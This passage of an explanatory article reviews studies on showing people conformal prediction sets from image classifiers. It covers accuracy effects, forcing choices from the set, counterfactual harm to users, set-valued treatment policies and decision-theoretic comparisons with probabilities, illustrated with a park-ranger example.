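| No predictions | 23.6% | 52.2% | – |
| Top label | 16.9% | 40.9% | 0% and 10% |
| Top ten labels | 36.3% | 30.1% | 60% and 20% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 51.1% | 90% and 90% |

According to the study's abstract, sets help especially when they are small, but according to its introduction, they help regardless of size. Both statements fit the results, depending on the comparison. Sets beat the top-1 and top-10 displays in both columns, but compared with showing no predictions, they added more than 21 points in the first column and nothing in the second.

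The two columns contain different pictures, ten in each, so they do not show what would happen if the set for one picture grew. People without help did far better on the pictures with larger sets, which were evidently easier for people to label. The classifier was least useful on those pictures, and people who saw its top label or its top ten labels did worse than people without help, presumably because some of them believed it.

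This does not prove that sets work on unfamiliar inputs in general. The coverage guarantee did not apply to the corrupted pictures, because the calibration pictures were clean, but RAPS happened to return much longer sets and coverage on the chosen pictures stayed at 90%. The true label of a blurred teapot is also still on the list of possible labels, whereas any set for the hyena would have been wrong because its label was not on the list.

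Designers can't directly use the split between easy and hard pictures either, because Zhang and colleagues used the true labels to make it. A working system would have to estimate from the picture alone whether the classifier was likely to be wrong. Across all 16 pictures, people's accuracy was 41% without predictions, 63% with one predicted label, 64% with ten and 66% with prediction sets. Showing predictions greatly improved accuracy, but the choice of display made little difference overall.

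### Making people choose from the set

Participants in both trials could ignore the set. The alternative is to remove every other option, so that a ranger who sees {husky, wolf} can enter only "husky" or "wolf". Accuracy is then

coverage × (share of correct choices when the set contains the true label).

Suppose people must choose from the set they are given, and sets with 99% coverage are so long that people choose correctly only 80% of the time when the correct label is in the set. Their accuracy is then about 79%. Shorter sets with 95% coverage might raise that 80% to 90%, and accuracy to 85.5%. If coverage falls to 85% and the share of correct choices rises to 96%, accuracy drops to 81.6%. The set error rate that gives the highest accuracy therefore depends on the people as well as the classifier, and there is no reason to expect it to be a round number such as 5% or 10%.

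Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested two ways of giving people prediction sets, using 1,200 noisy photographs with 16 possible labels. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, covering every set that conformal prediction could produce with their classifier and calibration data. In the strict version, people had to choose a label from the set, while in the lenient version they could also click "Other" and pick any label.

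The strict version gave higher accuracy at every error rate worth considering. The classifier alone was right on 84.8% of pictures and people alone on 76.0%, so these people had good reason to defer to it. The result could well reverse for a specialist who was right on 95% of pictures.

To explain the difference, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez counted two kinds of answer in the lenient version. Right answers when the set had missed the true label were rarer than wrong answers when the set contained it. This only partly supports the restriction, because some of those wrong answers may have been other labels from the same set, which a restriction would not prevent.

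### Finding the best error rate from people's answers

With 120 calibration pictures there are 120 possible thresholds, and testing each one on people would require many answers. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reduce the number of answers needed with an assumption they call counterfactual monotonicity. It says that someone who picks the true label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set containing it, and that someone who fails to pick it when it is in the set would also have failed with any larger set.

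One answer therefore gives information about many thresholds. Suppose the animal is a husky and the ranger chooses correctly from {husky, wolf, coyote}. The assumption implies that the ranger would also have chosen correctly from {husky, wolf}. The algorithm tries the middle threshold first and rules out at least half of the remaining thresholds after each answer, so it needs about seven answers to learn something about all 120. It repeats this with new pictures and drops thresholds that are clearly worse than others.

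Nobody can test the assumption directly, because a person can see a picture for the first time only once. But a weaker version, about averages, can be tested. In the study, when a set contained the true label, people were more accurate if the set was smaller, except on easy pictures, where size hardly mattered. The algorithm also lost accuracy only gradually when the researchers scrambled the answers to break the assumption. When the scrambling affected every picture, a related algorithm that relies on the same assumption found a threshold at which people's accuracy was only 3.8% lower than at the best threshold.

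### When the restriction causes the mistake

If a ranger recognises the hyena in picture D but may choose only from the set {wolf}, she has to enter a label she knows is false. The same happens with a known animal whenever the set leaves out its label.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines harm as a person being wrong with the system when they would have been right alone. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, harm occurs exactly when the person would have been right alone and the set omits the true label.

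The builder can measure harm before anybody uses the system by asking people to label the calibration pictures without help, then counting the correct answers that the sets would have ruled out. Suppose a ranger working alone is right on 800 of 1,000 pictures, and 50 of the sets omit the true label. If she was right on 20 of those 50, the harm is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. If the other sets correct 90 of her mistakes, her accuracy still rises from 80% to 87%, even though she now mislabels 20 pictures that she would have labelled correctly alone.

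If only the weaker assumption about averages holds, the builder gets a range for the harm instead of a single number. The lower end is still 2%. The upper end also includes possible harm on the 950 pictures whose sets contain the true label. The ranger alone was wrong on 170 of them, and with the sets she makes at most 170 mistakes on average. If she would have got every one of those pictures right alone, the mistakes would add at most 17 percentage points to the harm. The harm is therefore between 2% and 19%, a range too wide to be much use for a decision. Straitouri and colleagues also found that the gap was often large in their experiments.

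To keep harm below a chosen limit, they use conformal risk control, which picks the threshold from the calibration data. A threshold is acceptable if

(number of harmful sets + 1) / (number of calibration pictures + 1)

is at most the limit. With 1,000 pictures and a limit of 1%, the sets may rule out at most nine answers that people got right alone. This controls the actual harm only under the stronger, untestable assumption.

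Straitouri and colleagues applied the method to the noisy photographs, first with five classifiers and a statistical model of how people choose, then with the real answers from the earlier study. Every threshold caused some harm unless it put all the labels in every set. The thresholds that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on harm.

How much accuracy to give up is a moral question as well as a statistical one. For labels like "bottle" and "clock", most people would choose the higher average accuracy. But a doctor who had the right diagnosis and was forced to enter a different one would have a serious complaint, even if the system saved more patients than it harmed. The definition also counts every mistake equally, so a missed rash counts as much as a missed stroke. In medicine, it seems much safer to let doctors choose a label outside the set and accept some loss of average accuracy.

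### What changes with experts

All three groups of participants came from Prolific, a website where members of the public take part in studies for pay. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call their participants "experts", although recognising objects such as clocks requires no special training. They report that their study cost £7,150 and note that one of the same size with doctors would cost far more.

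Experts might benefit less from seeing prediction sets and be harmed more by having to choose from them. Someone who is usually right without help makes fewer mistakes that a set could correct and gives more correct answers that it could exclude. But experts may also be better at noticing when the correct label is missing from the set.

Straitouri and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jain and colleagues of a tool that suggests several possible skin conditions from photographs and a patient's history. Doctors and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. This result is encouraging for the tool as a whole, but it does not show whether a calibrated set works better than, say, the three most probable conditions.

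### Sets of treatments

Treatment decisions add a further complication, because records show what happened after the treatment a patient received but not which treatment would have been best. In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) point out that different algorithms trained on the same records often recommend different treatments for the same patient, particularly when several would work about equally well. A single recommendation is then rather arbitrary. Their method recommends a set of treatments and leaves the final choice to a clinician, who may know about side effects, costs or the patient's wishes.

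One method from Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues starts from a range for each treatment's average outcome. Suppose the ranges are 70 to 80 for treatment 1, 66 to 76 for treatment 2 and 50 to 65 for treatment 3, where higher is better. The set includes every treatment whose upper end is at least 70, the highest lower end, so it is {1, 2}. If the ranges are valid for every patient, the set contains at least one of the best treatments with the chosen probability for each patient, not only on average. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues acknowledge that few methods provide such ranges.

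Coverage does not measure how well the patient will do, because the clinician might pick the worst treatment in the set. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues therefore model the clinician with a choice function, which gives the probability of picking each treatment in the set, and calculate the resulting average outcome.

The simplest way to evaluate a prediction set is to assume that the clinician picks from it at random. If the true average outcomes are 80 for treatment 1 and 60 for treatment 2, the set {1, 2} has an expected outcome of 70. This estimate is cautious as long as clinicians do better than chance. Another way is to assume that the clinician picks each treatment in proportion to how often similar patients received it. If 30% received treatment 1 and 10% received treatment 2, the clinician would pick treatment 1 three times out of four, and the expected outcome would be 75.

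This is a sensible way to compare sets before a trial, and it could work for the ranger too. But past prescriptions come from clinicians who had not seen the set, so the estimate may be wrong if seeing it changes how clinicians choose. For example, they might take "1 or 2" to mean that the two treatments are equally good and pick the cheaper one.

### Would probabilities be better?

A prediction set contains less information than the probabilities and threshold used to compute it, which raises the question of why anyone should show people the set at all. The probabilities are already available, and no one can recover them from the set.

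Suppose the ranger has to decide whether to close a trail. Closing it has a utility of 50 whatever the animal is. Leaving it open has a utility of 100, or 0 if the animal is a wolf. For picture B, where "wolf" has a probability of 0.44, leaving the trail open has an expected utility of 56, so it is better than closing it. If "wolf" had a probability of 0.54 and "husky" 0.44, leaving it open would have an expected utility of only 46, and closing would be better. In both cases, the earlier cutoff of 0.42 gives the set {husky, wolf}, so the ranger can't tell from the set alone which choice is better.

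This argument is correct for somebody who wants the best average result and has calibrated probabilities, meaning that among all the inputs that receive the same list of probabilities, each label occurs at the rate listed for it. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) restates the known result that, in this case, no other way of turning the probabilities into actions has a higher expected utility than acting as if they were true.

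They then consider someone who wants protection from bad results. For each input x, this person wants a promised minimum utility ν(x) such that

P[u(a(x), y) ≥ ν(x)] ≥ 1 − α,

where a(x) is the chosen action and u(a(x), y) is its utility if the true label is y. With α = 0.1, the result may fall below the promise at most one time in ten. The aim is to make the average promise as high as possible. In finance, the highest minimum that an action can promise in this way is its value at risk.

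The max-min rule turns a prediction set into such a promise. For each action, the person finds the lowest utility over the labels in the set, then takes the action whose lowest utility is highest. For {husky, wolf}, leaving the trail open could give 0 and closing it always gives 50, so the ranger closes it. The set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, so the person gets at least the promised utility at least 90% of the time. Kiyani and colleagues prove that no other rule has a better worst case if the person knows only the sets and their coverage.

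They also prove that such a person needs only a prediction set. Any method of choosing actions whose guarantees hold 90% of the time defines a set for each input, made up of the labels for which the chosen action would meet its guarantee. These sets contain the true label 90% of the time, and applying the max-min rule to them guarantees at least as much as the original method.

The result does not apply to every prediction set, though. The best sets depend on the utilities and need not consist of all the labels above a cutoff. For picture B, the ranger closes the trail and gets 50 whether or not the set includes "coyote" and "fox". Including them raises coverage, which allows smaller sets for other pictures where an extra label would lower the utility. A rule that minimises the average number of labels does not account for this trade. Kiyani and colleagues report that, in experiments on medical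 diagnosis and recommendations, sets built for the utilities gave better results than standard conformal sets at every level of risk they tried.

### Which assumptions decide

The choice between the two approaches depends on what the person is trying to achieve. Someone who labels thousands of holiday photographs should want the best average result and can use probabilities. A value-at-risk goal makes more sense when one bad result matters a great deal and good results elsewhere don't make up for it.

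Even then, "worst case" means only the worst case inside the set. In picture A, the clear husky, "fox" has a probability of 0.01. Suppose a fox would mean rabies in the park, so that leaving the trail open with a fox nearby has a utility of −10,000. The set is {husky}, so the max-min rule selects leaving the trail open, which has a worst-case utility of 100 within the set. But the expected utility of leaving it open is −4, compared with 50 for closing it. The rule is meant for cautious people, yet it selects the riskier action here because a goal of being right 90% of the time doesn't account for how bad the other 10% can be. A person who fears rare disasters needs a weighted loss, or the probability of the disaster itself.

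The probabilities also have to be trustworthy. Checking a full list of probabilities is hard with a thousand labels, since hardly any two pictures get the same list. Conformal coverage does not require calibrated probabilities, which helps a builder whose network is poorly calibrated. But a guarantee based on coverage holds only on average, so it may fail much more often for pictures taken at night than for those taken by day.

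Finally, somebody has to know the utilities. If the builder knows them, a computer can apply the max-min rule and the ranger doesn't need to see a set. If only the ranger knows them, the builder can't design the best sets for her and has to use an ordinary score. The case for showing people a set is strongest when they know something the classifier doesn't, such as which animals a farmer reported that morning, but probabilities could serve them just as well then.

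Of the studies here, the trial by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to directly testing how showing probabilities affects people's choices, because its top-1 and top-10 displays included them. People did better with those displays on easy pictures and better with sets on hard corrupted ones, where the probabilities had become misleading. The displays also differed in length, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues propose a comparison with recalibrated probabilities as a next step. A set that also lists a calibrated probability for each label would be worth testing too.

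### Choosing what to show

A builder has to decide what the person sees for each kind of output. Sets of two or three labels are the easiest to justify showing, since both trials found them useful or at least not much worse than other displays. Putting the most probable label first, as Zhang and colleagues did, has no downside. Including a "something else" option is also wise, unless a trial with the actual users has shown that they do better without it and the remaining harm is acceptable.

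Sets with a single label helped people most in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, but they can also do the most harm, because nothing on the screen prompts people to check the label. The choice between showing such a label to a person and logging it without review should depend on how often single labels for that class are wrong under those conditions, as it did in the audit.

Very long sets may be worth hiding. On the corrupted pictures with about 91 labels per set, people did as well without predictions as with them. Handing these cases to a person doesn't fully solve the problem, though. Cresswell and colleagues found that people without help were also less accurate on the inputs that got large sets. Those inputs may need more time, a second opinion or a better photograph.

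An empty set needs its own message. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez let people choose from all the labels when the set is empty, and Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues treat it as leaving the whole decision to the clinician. A separate flag for unfamiliar inputs also needs plain wording, such as "this picture is unlike those used to train the system".

The system can also ask for the ranger's own answer before it shows the set. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants chose to work this way. It takes longer, and none of these trials tested requiring it, but it would keep people from immediately adopting a bad suggestion. It would also record their unaided answers, which are needed to estimate harm.

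The wording shown with a prediction set can easily promise too much. Participants in Cresswell and colleagues' trial read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" above the list, but the 92% was an average over all comments, not the probability for the comment on the screen. People with conformal sets chose a label from the set 92% of the time in that task, which suggests that they took the number seriously. It doesn't show that they chose a label outside the set when the set was wrong, since ignoring 8% of the sets at random would give the same figure.

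A more accurate message for the ranger would be "In tests on daytime pictures, lists of two animals included the right one about 90 times in 100." This includes the test conditions and the size of the list, and both numbers can come from the audit. The message should also include instructions for reading the list. For a predictor trained on single labels, these could be "The animal is probably one of these. If you see two animals, enter both. If it is none of these, choose 'something else'." She could then answer correctly for the husky and the fox in picture C, and for the hyena in picture D, even though the sets themselves don't mean "all of these" or "none of these".
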